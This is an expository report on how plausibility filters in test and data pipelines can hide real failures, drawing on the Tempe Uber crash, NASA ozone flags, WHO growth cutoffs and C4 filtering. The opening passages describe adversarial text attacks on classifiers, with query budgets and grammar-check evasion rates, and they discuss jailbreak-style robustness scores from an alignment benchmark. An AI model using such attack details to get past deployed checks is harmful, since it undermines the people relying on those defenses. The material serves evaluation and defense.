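Automatic checks in the deployed system can limit an attacker too. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues that attacks need correct grammar because a grammar checker can easily detect errors. That applies only if the deployed system runs a grammar checker, and even then many attacks would get through. The checker that Dyrmishi and colleagues tried found errors in 17.7 per cent of the altered reviews. A developer should therefore use the same checks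 in testing as in the deployed system, and no others.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. Under the stricter limits, TextFooler's search used an average of 27 queries to the classifier per sentence and succeeded 10.6 per cent of the time, while a more thorough search used 4,432 queries and succeeded 12.0 per cent of the time. If a service blocks users after 100 queries, the shorter search is the more relevant test. That limit doesn't apply if the attacker can run their own copy of the model.

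Newer attacks also read more naturally. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to write the altered sentences and reports that they preserve the meaning and sound more natural, although only four people rated them. As attacks become more natural, a filter that removes unnatural text catches fewer of them, but it still removes awkwardly worded attacks that work.

Naturalness is easier to separate from meaning in program code than in reviews. Consistently renaming a program's variables normally leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a model that then changes its assessment of the code has made a mistake, even if the new names look odd. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) finds that attacks of this kind often produce unnatural code and trains a judge model to detect it. It reports that the judge agrees with people, but part of its evidence is puzzling because it treats low p-values in a Mann–Whitney test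 as a sign of agreement, when they normally indicate a difference. Detecting odd names may help to defend a model, but their oddness is a poor reason to leave the failures out of a test.

### Adversarial scenarios in an alignment benchmark

The deliberate attacks that apparently lowered the plausibility ratings in Petrova and Burden's benchmark also exposed a common weakness. The benchmark has 904 scenarios in six categories, including robustness, which measures whether a model keeps behaving well when someone tries to break its rules. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models tested, including the three best overall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first, averaged 4.03 out of 5 for robustness and 4.88 for safety. Companies have since released newer models, so these scores are mainly useful for comparing the categories.

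The study doesn't show that the least plausible scenarios reveal the most failures. It reports plausibility as an average over the sample of 100 scenarios that people rated, and failures by category and behaviour. The main text does not compare the two scenario by scenario. If the sample had the same mix as the whole benchmark, only about 8 of the 100 scenarios tested robustness, too few for a useful comparison within that category. Petrova and Burden have published the scenarios and the individual scores, so another team could collect more plausibility ratings and check.

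A plausibility cut-off would be risky because only 75 of the benchmark's 904 scenarios test robustness. If those were the least plausible ones, a filter that removed the bottom tenth would delete all of them. The best models' overall scores would probably rise, since they would no longer face the tests they handle worst.

### Strange inputs that nobody chose

Accidents can produce the same strange inputs as an attacker. Alcorn and colleagues used a program to rotate objects into poses in which an image classifier misidentified them, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes their method as an attack that is allowed to change the pose in any way. On the road, a collision or a strong wind can leave a lorry in such a pose.

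In June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a lorry that was lying on its side on a motorway in Taiwan. The driver reportedly told police that the car's driver-assistance system was on. The crash shows that an overturned lorry belongs in a test set, though it doesn't prove that the lorry's pose confused the system. A filter that compares images with ordinary traffic could easily reject an image of one.

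The probability per journey also understates the danger, because many cars can meet the same overturned lorry. Suppose a lorry overturns on a stretch of motorway once in ten years and blocks a lane for an hour. The chance that this happens in any given hour is about 1 in 88,000. But if it does, 3,000 cars may approach the lorry in that hour, and those that run the same software may all make the same mistake.

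Some programs are also most useful in rare conditions. In their 1995 study, Miller and colleagues simulated a computer that had run out of memory, and 25 of 53 programs crashed. Among them were the programs for logging in and checking disk space, which an administrator might need in order to fix the problem. A test filter based on how computers normally run would have excluded this scenario.

An input can likewise be rare among all users but routine for some of them, as Icelandic text was for Sverrisson. Suppose one user in 10,000 writes in a language that a chatbot always misunderstands. Removing these conversations from a test hardly changes the overall failure rate, but the chatbot still fails those users every time.

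## Who decides what counts as impossible

The programs that failed on Icelandic text contained assumptions about which characters people type. A plausibility filter contains similar assumptions about what can happen, which somebody has to choose. How far to trust those choices depends mainly on why that person thinks a scenario can't happen.

### Five grounds for calling a scenario impossible

| Ground | Example | What would overturn it | What to do with the scenario |
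|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | an order that is both paid and unpaid at the same moment | showing that the two statements concern different things or times | remove it |
| Physics | a car that brakes from 50 km/h to a stop in one metre | a measurement showing that the limit is wrong | remove it |
| A rule | a pedestrian crosses where the law forbids it | one person who breaks the rule | keep it |
| Absence from the data | an ozone reading lower than any on record | one confirmed case, or proof that the records could not have included one | keep it and flag it |
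| "Nobody would do that" | a customer orders the same meal 40 times in an hour | one person who does it, or a good reason to do it | keep it |

Only logic and physics justify removing a scenario as impossible. If a scenario really contradicts itself or breaks a law of nature, it can't occur in use, so removing it can't hide a genuine failure. The other grounds concern what people have done so far or are supposed to do, and a single counterexample refutes them. Testers can also remove a scenario because it has no right answer, but they don't need to call it impossible to do so.

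Weak reasons for ruling out a scenario are easy to mistake for strong ones. Two records can contradict each other when one of them is wrong, as in a disputed delivery, but the scenario can look logically impossible. Similarly, a braking limit that an engineer chose for a smoother ride can be mistaken for a physical limit.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

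The gap was narrower than that phrase suggests. The software assigned most recognised objects a likely goal. For a vehicle in a lane, this was normally to continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from the person's movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

In this case it never did. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software then switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms.

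If the designers had a reason for leaving out such crossings, it was presumably that people are supposed to use crosswalks. The woman did break Arizona law, but that law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, which would be unnecessary if pedestrians always followed the rules.

People at Uber had plenty of evidence against the assumption. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it. But Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager to assess such risks.

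The assumption was only part of the cause. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17. Still, a test with someone pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block might well have exposed the weakness, and a filter based on the designers' assumption would have rejected that test.

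The investigation also shows how a design choice can be mistaken for a physical limit. Uber's software capped braking at 7 m/s², the same figure Xiao and colleagues use as the maximum for feasible motion. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s².

### The ozone readings that NASA kept

According to a popular story, NASA missed the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica because its software threw away the low readings. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace the story, but none of the colleagues who had heard it could supply any facts. He then published a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who wrote that the software had flagged the readings as doubtful but never deleted them.

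The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year. The software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units. Dobson units are the standard measure of how much ozone lies above a place. McPeters considered the 180-unit limit reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

In July 1984, while processing data from the previous October, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. The usual first suspicion in such cases is a faulty sensor, according to the climate science website RealClimate (2017). The team compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, but the station's figure was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

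The flags also had a technical cause, described in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). To calculate total ozone, the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. Their totals ranged from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process a value far below 200. The team extrapolated the profiles to lower totals and recalculated. New data from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's low readings, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference. A British team published its own discovery first, in May 1985.

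The readings were therefore kept and re-examined, though a wrong reference measurement delayed the result by several months. Both accounts come from scientists with reputations to defend, but these scientists give specific dates and admit the delay. McPeters blamed the myth on a wrong answer given in a television interview by a colleague who had not been directly involved.

### Patients whom the rules flag

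Health researchers use plausibility rules to find typing errors in medical records. Several teams have measured how often these rules are right, and their results give a better idea of the trade-off than a single famous case does.

Many studies of children's growth use limits that the World Health Organization recommended in 1995. In one common version, the researcher compares a child's weight or body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) with reference children of the same age and sex:

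z = 2(x − M) / (x₂ − M),

where x is the child's value, M is the reference median and x₂ is the reference value two standard deviations above the average. A z above 5 counts as "biologically implausible". If the median is 16 and x₂ is 20, for example, the rule flags any body mass index above 26.

Freedman, Lawman and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of the WHO cutoffs for biologically implausible values*, applied the cutoffs to 26,480 children and teenagers in a US health survey. The cutoffs flagged 277 of them, nearly all for high values. All but one of the 186 children flagged for a high weight or body mass index also had both an arm and a waist measurement in the top 5 per cent for their age and sex. If the flagged values had been errors, these other measurements should have looked ordinary.

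If z-scores followed a bell curve, about 1 child in 4 million would have a z above 5. In the survey, about 1 child in 270 exceeded the limit for body mass index. One reason is that the reference children were measured between 1963 and 1994, and obesity has become far more common since the early 1970s. Removing the flagged children would have lowered the measured obesity rate from 16.0 to 15.5 per cent overall, and from 18.3 to 16.6 per cent among non-Hispanic Black boys.

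The limits matter more in some groups than in others. Freedman, Lawman and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence and validity of high, biologically implausible values*, found that the limits flagged 2.7 per cent of measurements from 8.8 million low-income children aged 2 to 4.

Ordinary medical records probably contain more typing errors than a carefully run survey, so a value flagged as implausible in them is more likely to be wrong. *Body weight and height data in electronic medical records of children* reports error rates of 0.4 to 1.0 per cent, depending on age, at one large Californian health provider. Excluding implausible values caught 82.5 per cent of the errors for ages 14 to 18 but only 10.9 per cent for children under two, so a rule that rejects some correct measurements can still miss most of the errors.

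Rules about sex and pregnancy catch many real errors. Cai, DeBerardinis and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions*, studied a large US research database. They first looked only at people whose gender matched their sex at birth, and found 209 men with a pregnancy-related entry. Across 167 conditions that affect only one sex, 0.86 per cent of patients had an entry that conflicted with their sex. Genetic data for 978 of these patients confirmed the recorded sex every time, so the conflicting diagnoses were probably wrong.

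But people whose gender differs from their sex at birth made up 1.11 per cent of the database and between 10 and 15 per cent of the conflicts. A rule that deleted every conflict would affect them at about ten times the rate expected from their share of the database.

A pregnant patient can be marked "male" in a medical record because that field may contain a legal sex, a gender identity or a clerk's mistake. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes nine patients with confusing combinations of entries, including a woman whose record gave her husband's first name as her preferred name. After reading the patients' charts, researchers concluded that three were transgender and six were not, which they could not have determined from the sex and gender fields alone.

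Some researchers' rules allow for such cases. *Leveraging electronic health records to identify risk factors for recurrent pregnancy loss* includes anyone with a record of pregnancy, whatever the gender field contains. Limoncella, Girardi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Pregnancies in Population‐Based Data Sources*, identified about 2.7 million pregnancies in European records. They do not list recorded sex among their criteria for excluding a person, but they exclude anyone younger than 12 or older than 55, even though pregnancies occur outside that range.

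### Errors that someone can still correct

A wrong limit does much less damage if the flagged cases are kept and someone has to review them. NASA's limit was too high for the Antarctic spring of 1983, but the flagged readings were kept and the team checked them. In the US health survey, the database flagged unusual values and staff had to verify each one. That is a large part of why Freedman and colleagues could trust the extreme values years later.

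Reviewing what a filter excludes can take little effort. *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts* describes growth charts for children with genetic disorders. Automatic cleaning removed heights that looked implausible, and the researchers then checked the exclusions by hand. They found three patients whose conditions can cause extreme growth, two with Marfan syndrome and one with Prader-Willi syndrome, and put them back.

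Keeping the data is not enough if nobody investigates it. According to Bhartia and McPeters, an earlier NASA instrument launched in 1970 had occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica, but it was unclear at the time whether these values were errors.

Deleting implausible values can hide real cases. *Development, internal and external evaluation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes an AI tool for monitoring children's growth. Before the analysis, a program deleted every height or weight more than 5 standard deviations from the average. Most of those values may well have been errors, but if one belonged to a child with a serious growth disorder, nobody could tell from the cleaned data. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* handled the same problem better by keeping 20 children with an implausible body mass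 index in its main analysis and leaving them out only in a separate check.

### What each decider can see

Several kinds of people, and some programs, set limits on generated scenarios. They have different knowledge and different reasons to prefer a narrow limit.

| Decider | Can know | Gains from a narrow limit | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | how the system works and what it is meant to handle | fewer failures to fix and an earlier release | people who don't behave as the design expects |
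| Makers of reference data | what they recorded and how | a cleaner data set | people they never recorded, and changes since then |
| A judge model | patterns in its training text | nothing, but its operator saves reviewers' time | situations that people rarely write about |
| Paid raters | what most people would recognise | faster work, if the pay is per item | specialist work and lives unlike their own |
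| Regulators | accident reports and what companies tell them | rules that are easy to apply and compare | new situations and unreported ones |

A designer can have good reasons for a narrow limit. Uber delayed emergency braking because a false alarm could have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. But the benefit may have been smaller than the company thought. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and told investigators that false alarms had not increased, although by then its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

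A judge model can confuse unusual scenarios with impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models assign to different sentences. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer". Only the explorer could conceivably write a ticket, but brakes are more closely associated with cars. Under some conditions, every model tested did worse than chance. The study used older models such as Llama 3 and did not ask them for verdicts, so the result applies most directly to filters that score how likely a text is. Judge models that give verdicts have their own bias, such as rating real conversations about harmful requests as unrealistic.

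People make this distinction better when asked the right question. In the experiments in *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could intuitively tell probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events apart. But when asked to rate how likely the events were, they gave impossible and inconceivable ones essentially the same score, close to zero. A developer who wants to know why a scenario seems wrong should therefore ask raters to choose a reason instead of a number. If raters disagree, as they did about many altered images, that is a reason to ask an expert rather than delete the scenario.

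Regulators often depend on the companies they oversee. Under Arizona's rules in March 2018, a company that tested cars with nobody inside had to declare that it met certain requirements, but the state had no process for checking the declaration. Uber tested with an operator in the car, so it didn't have to submit a declaration.

Any of these deciders may never have encountered the situation being judged. Test drivers, nurses and customer-service staff often have, which is a good reason to involve them.

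### The case for a fixed limit

A serious argument for a firm limit is that without one, a tester can always invent a failure and a company can always dismiss it as far-fetched. Two companies that use different limits can't compare their failure rates, and a regulator can't tell whether either system is good enough. In driving tests, the choice of reference driver can decide whether a crash counts as avoidable, so a regulator that doesn't name one lets each company pick the one that suits it best.

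This is a good argument for a fixed limit on what counts towards a score, and the limit should be set before anyone sees the results. Suppose a system fails 30 of 1,000 tests, or 3 per cent. If the company then declares 50 of the scenarios implausible, including 20 of the failures, the failure rate drops to 10 in 950, or about 1.1 per cent.

But testers can keep a fixed limit and still run the scenarios outside it, reporting those failures in a separate list with no pass mark. The regulator gets a comparable score and can still see that the car doesn't brake for someone crossing in the middle of a block. Invented failures are also less of a problem than claimed, because a crash that no system could have avoided isn't a genuine failure.

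A limit can also be wrong even when researchers agree on it. Many researchers have used the 1995 limits for children's growth, which makes their studies easier to compare. But if those studies all exclude the same very heavy children, they will all underestimate obesity.

### A procedure for setting the limit

A fair procedure starts with a written reason for every rule in the filter, which should name one of the five grounds and the evidence that would overturn the rule. The World Health Organization's 1995 report described values beyond its limits as likely errors but didn't justify the specific numbers, according to Freedman and colleagues. They suspect the limits were based partly on how rare such values are in a bell curve. If the report had stated that reason, other researchers could have checked it against data on real children much sooner.

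Each rule also needs a named owner who receives objections and has to answer them. In October 1983, a member of the British team wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low ozone values he was seeing in Antarctica. The centre forwarded his letter internally, but there is no record that it reached the team with the satellite data. That team had not yet processed the October readings, so it could not have confirmed his values immediately. But if the letter had gone to the right person, the team would have known what to look for and that the British had ground measurements for comparison.

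People who know the setting should be able to appeal a rule, and someone other than the rule's owner should decide the appeal. They should only have to show that a situation can occur and that the system could respond well, not that the situation is common. The Tempe car's test drivers would have been suitable experts because they had seen people cross away from crosswalks. For a health database, the experts should include patients whom the rule tends to flag and clinicians who treat rare conditions.

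Finally, each rule needs a review date. *Prevalence of Obesity Among Elementary School Children in Cyprus* (2025) still excludes children whose body mass index is more than 5 standard deviations from the reference average, even though it aims to measure obesity. Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as a sudden rise in rejections, a launch in a new country or a change in the law.

The paperwork is manageable because each filter rule needs only one entry, however many scenarios it rejects. A judge model has no list of rules, but a developer can require it to choose one of the five grounds for each rejection. If the model chooses a rule, missing data or "nobody would do that", the scenario stays in the test set. If it chooses logic or physics, a person or a separate program should confirm the claim before anyone deletes the scenario, because the model may have mistaken the unusual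 for the impossible.

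## How to audit what a filter removed

Running the system on a few hundred randomly chosen rejected scenarios can give a usable estimate of the hidden share, the fraction of genuine failures that the filter removes. A written reason for each rule makes the filter easier to challenge, but it doesn't show how many failures the filter hides.

### Keeping the rejects

Auditors can't sample deleted scenarios, so the audit depends on a log of rejected scenarios kept from the filter's first run. The table shows what a log entry might contain if a language-model judge rejected a scenario about a disputed delivery.

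| What to store | Example | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario as generated | the customer's goal, the order record and the pass conditions | running the system on it later |
| Score and threshold | 0.41, with a threshold of 0.6 | sorting rejects into bands |
| Reason | "the customer contradicts the order record" | finding rules that are often wrong |
| Filter version | judge model, prompt and date | separating old rejections from new ones |
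| Any rewritten version | the customer now says that the order is late | comparing the two versions |
| Topic, language and length | disputed delivery, Portuguese, 12 messages | finding groups that lose the most tests |

Keeping the original matters most when the filter rewrites scenarios, because the rewrite replaces it in the test set. Developers who keep both versions can run the system on each. If the system fails on the original but passes the rewrite, and the original could occur in real use, the rewrite has hidden a failure. If the filter rewrites single messages, as Petri's does, developers also need to log the preceding conversation so that a tester can restore it and send the original message.

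Text takes up little space. For simulated drives, storing the settings and the random seed, the number from which the generator starts its random choices, may take less space than storing the full drive. That works only if the developer also keeps the same version of the generator.

### Sampling, running and judging

The next step is to group the rejects by score and draw a random sample from each group. An engineer who picks the most interesting rejects may find more failures, but can't use them to estimate how many failures the other rejects contain. If the filter gives no scores, as with most human reviewers, the engineer can group the rejects by reason for rejection.

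The developers then run the system on the sampled rejects with the same settings and number of attempts as for accepted scenarios. Extra attempts on the rejects would exaggerate the share of failures that the filter hid.

People need to judge only the scenarios that the system failed. They decide whether each failure is genuine, meaning that the situation could occur in use and a better response was available. They shouldn't know whether the filter rejected a scenario, since knowing may lead them to look for reasons to agree. The simplest way to hide the filter's result is to mix in failures from the accepted scenarios, which need judging anyway because some may be false alarms.

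Two people should judge each failure independently. If they disagree, the developers can calculate the hidden share with and without the disputed cases. Dropping these cases, as Riccio and Tonella did with disputed images, may remove the edge cases that the audit is meant to find.

### An example with 20,000 candidates

Suppose a generator produces 20,000 candidates and the filter rejects 4,000. The developers sort the rejects into three bands and sample 100 from each.

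| Band | Rejected | Sampled | Genuine failures in the sample | Estimated failures in the band | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 80 | 27 |
| Middling | 2,000 | 100 | 3 | 60 | 34 |
| Extreme | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All | 4,000 | 300 | 11 | 140 | 44 |

Each sampled scenario stands for 10 in the borderline and extreme bands and for 20 in the middling band. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another, is

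√ Σ N² p(1 − p) / n,

where N is the size of a band, n is the size of its sample, p is the share of genuine failures in that sample, and the sum runs over the bands. Here it is √(736 + 1,164), or about 44.

The developers ran all 16,000 accepted scenarios and found 320 genuine failures. The estimated hidden share is therefore 140 / (140 + 320), or about 30 per cent. Two standard errors either side of 140 gives a range of roughly 50 to 230 hidden failures, or a hidden share of about 14 to 42 per cent. This range is only approximate because the samples contained so few failures, but it is enough to show that the filter hides a substantial number.

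The failure rate would not have revealed the problem, because genuine failures make up 2 per cent of the accepted scenarios and about 2.3 per cent of all 20,000 candidates.

The bands show where the failures are. Borderline rejects contain genuine failures four times as often as accepted scenarios do, so accepting that band would recover about 80 failures and reduce the hidden share to about 13 per cent. The developers should first check how many false alarms the band would add. The bands add little precision to the estimated total in this example, since a plain random sample of 300 rejects would have had a standard error of about 42.

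If they need a more precise total, they should sample more of the middling band, which contributes most to the error. With another 200 scenarios from that band and the same failure rate, the standard error would fall to about 34. They should also check every verdict in that band, because one wrong verdict changes the estimate by 20 failures.

### A band with no failures in the sample

The formula gives a standard error of zero for the extreme band, which wrongly suggests that the band certainly contains no failures. Suppose that a share p of its scenarios are genuine failures. The chance that a random sample of n scenarios contains none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still produce an empty sample 5 per cent of the time, set

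(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Zero failures in 100 scenarios is therefore compatible with a failure share of up to about 3 per cent, or 30 failures among the 1,000 extreme rejects. If there were 30, and the estimates for the other bands were right, the filter would hide 170 of 490 genuine failures, or 35 per cent.

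If the developers sampled 300 extreme rejects and found no failures, the upper limit on the number of failures in the band would fall to about 10. Ruling out failures altogether would take many more runs. If the band contained a single genuine failure, the developers would have to run 950 of its 1,000 scenarios to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

### Passing real incidents through the filter

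Sampling the rejects depends on people's judgement of what could occur. Records of real incidents don't require that judgement because the incidents did occur. Developers can put these records into the same format as the generated scenarios, pass them through the filter and count the rejections. Rejecting a real incident as implausible is an error, although it may be correct to reject one as irrelevant to the system under test.

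If a filter rejects 9 of 60 incidents as implausible, its estimated error rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 27 per cent. If it rejects none, its error rate for incidents of that kind could still be as high as 5 per cent, by the rule of three.

For driving systems, one source is the crash reports that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, collects on vehicles with automated driving. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, turn these reports into simulated tests. They started with 2,295 crashes and removed those with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original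 set.

These cuts make sense for generating tests, but an incident test should start from the full set of crashes, including those with reversing cars. Parashar and Fan also have a language model paraphrase the descriptions and replace crashes that don't suit the simulator or the system with plausible alternatives. For one group of crashes, the records contained no useful details, so the model invented them. Whether a filter accepts these altered or invented descriptions is weak evidence of whether it would accept the real crashes.

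Only 9 of the 235 crashes, or about 4 per cent, happened in a work zone. Parashar and Fan generated 20 scenarios and tested a simple driving program on them. The program collided in four of the scenarios as first generated, and all four contained a work zone, one of them by mistake. It often drove into the traffic cones. A filter that removed the least common situations could have removed all four scenarios.

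A filter that checks motion needs positions and speeds, which crash reports seldom contain. *Ozone* (2026), a platform for transport research, therefore treats the reported facts and the reconstructed motion as different kinds of evidence. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the missing details, then compares the simulated crash with the report. The simulated crash must happen within 5 metres of the reported location. The points of impact must be within two clock-face positions of those reported, where 12 is the front of the vehicle, and each vehicle must turn or go straight as reported.

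Many different motions could pass these checks, so a filter that rejects one reconstruction may be rejecting a bad guess rather than the crash. Developers can make several reconstructions of each crash and look most closely at the crashes whose reconstructions are all rejected. A language-model judge can instead read the crash report directly. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) favors using the reports directly in its work on driving safety, because it is unclear how realistic simulations made from them are.

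Developers can add incidents from other collections. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) draws 100 of the 2,538 cases in another NHTSA database. For a chatbot, the equivalent records are complaints and conversations that staff had to take over. The records should include harmful requests, since language-model judges tend to rate even real ones as unrealistic. The incidents should also be more recent than the filter, or at least absent from the data used to build it.

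An incident test is a useful check on the people who judge the sampled rejects, because they may share the assumptions built into the filter about what can happen. It doesn't measure how much the filter hides. Some crashes are entirely another driver's fault, so a rejected crash is a situation that can happen, but the system wouldn't necessarily handle it badly. Incident records also leave out unreported incidents.

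### What a word list removed from the web

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined a filter's rejects on a large scale. They studied C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of web pages used to train language models. C4's creators had removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which a search engine had used to keep such words out of its suggested searches. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the collection with and without this filter and studied the difference.

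The word list removed 7.6 per cent of the pages, reducing the collection from 395 million to 365 million. But it removed about 21 per cent of the text, because the average rejected page was more than three times as long as the average accepted one. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, as do longer conversations to trigger a filter that checks every message.

Dodge and colleagues then randomly sampled 100,000 rejected pages and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also read 50 rejected pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

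The losses were very uneven. A classifier assigned each page to its most likely variety of English, and the researchers compared the removal rates.

| Variety of English assigned by the classifier | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The overall loss of 7.6 per cent doesn't show this difference. A test filter could do the same to customers who write in a particular dialect, so the log should include language and topic.

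The 42 per cent figure may be inaccurate, though, because the classifier made many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check pages from C4 that the classifier had assigned to that variety. They found recognisable features of the dialect in 44.7 per cent of the pages to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23.0 per cent of those to which it gave 90 per cent or more. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

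Even so, the bias is probably real. Deas and colleagues found that filtering with the word list made every grammatical feature of the dialect they measured less common in the collection. They also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language than in the English associated with white Americans. An audit that compares groups should therefore include hand checks of both the group labels and the rejected scenarios.

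The word list also missed much of what it was supposed to catch. The native speakers judged 28.9 per cent of the African American Language texts left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce. Some writers had disguised listed words with asterisks or different spellings.

Dodge and colleagues could audit what C4's filters removed because its creators had published the programs that built it, although running them cost thousands of dollars. A developer who stores rejected scenarios from the start avoids that expense.

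### Testing tools that count their discards

Software testers have reported discarded inputs for more than 25 years. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool checks it on random inputs. For example, inserting a number into an ordered list should produce another ordered list. This rule applies only to lists that are already ordered, so the tool discards the rest.

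QuickCheck, an influential tool of this kind introduced by Claessen and Hughes (2000), checks up to 1,000 candidates to find 100 valid inputs. If it finds fewer, it reports how many tests it ran, for example "Arguments exhausted after 64 tests". Without that count, a developer who saw that all the tests had passed could easily miss how few there were.

QuickCheck can also report what the accepted inputs looked like. In one run of the insertion test, 49 of the 100 accepted lists were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had more than one. Short lists pass the filter more often because they are more likely to be in order. An empty list always is, while a random list of two different numbers is in order half the time, and a list of five only once in 120. A faulty insertion program could work on the short lists and fail on longer ones.

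This filter discards only invalid lists, so an audit of its rejects would find no genuine failures. The accepted tests are still poor, so developers need to examine them as well as the rejects. Claessen and Hughes recommend replacing the filter with a generator that produces only ordered lists.

Northeastern University's *Lecture 13* gives a similar example with branching structures called trees, in which every number had to be even. The filter removed 91 of 100 random trees, and the 9 that remained were all very small. A generator that used only even numbers produced only valid trees, some of them large.

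Tools differ in how clearly they report discarded inputs. Current versions of QuickCheck count discarded tests and give up if there are too many per successful test, according to the source code on Hackage, an archive of Haskell software. Hypothesis, a popular tool for Python, replaces discarded inputs and doesn't count them towards the requested total, according to its documentation. A test that accepts only even numbers therefore runs about 200 times to complete 100 tests.

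In *Tyche*, Goldstein, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked at popular tools for six programming languages. Four could report how many inputs they had discarded, but two of those did so only if the programmer asked. Only one warned about a very high share of discards. The researchers designed a common log format that marks each input as passed, failed or discarded, with an optional explanation. Their program, also called Tyche, turns the log into charts. Scenario pipelines could use much the same format.

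Goldstein and colleagues also tested whether the charts help. For each of four programs, forty people ranked three sets of test inputs by how likely each set was to find bugs. On three of the programs, people made significantly fewer mistakes with the charts than with ordinary text output. On the fourth, most people ranked the sets correctly either way. The researchers think this was partly because the text output already included a warning that fewer than 10 per cent of the inputs in the worst set were valid. Most participants were students judging unfamiliar programs, so the benefit for working developers may differ.

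The charts also exposed faults in Hypothesis, including one that limited the size of test inputs and another that badly skewed their distribution. *Ephyra* (2026), a newer framework, uses records of which code the tests reached to improve the generator.

### Scenarios that nobody generated

An audit of rejects can't find a failure in a scenario that the generator never produced, however large the sample. Incident records can reveal some of these gaps. For each incident, developers can check whether the generator can produce anything similar, and count the incidents it can't reproduce separately from those the filter rejects. But incident records are also incomplete. Parashar and Fan list 25 combinations of road type, vehicle movements and work zone that their simulator allows, but only 14 appear in the 235 crashes. Their 20 scenarios cover 11 of those.

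A generator can also produce valid scenarios that are too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to create new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests understanding of what negative statements imply, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, separate calls to a language model checked them against the test's requirements, and the pipeline kept the first question that passed.

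One of the researchers accepted as valid 72.8 per cent of a sample of the generated questions for CondaQA and 88.7 per cent of a sample for DROP. In a separate comparison, researchers in the field often preferred the generated questions to human-written ones because the generated questions followed the instructions more closely.

Gill and colleagues then removed invalid and ambiguous questions and gave both versions to five models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score out of 100 for how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

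| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
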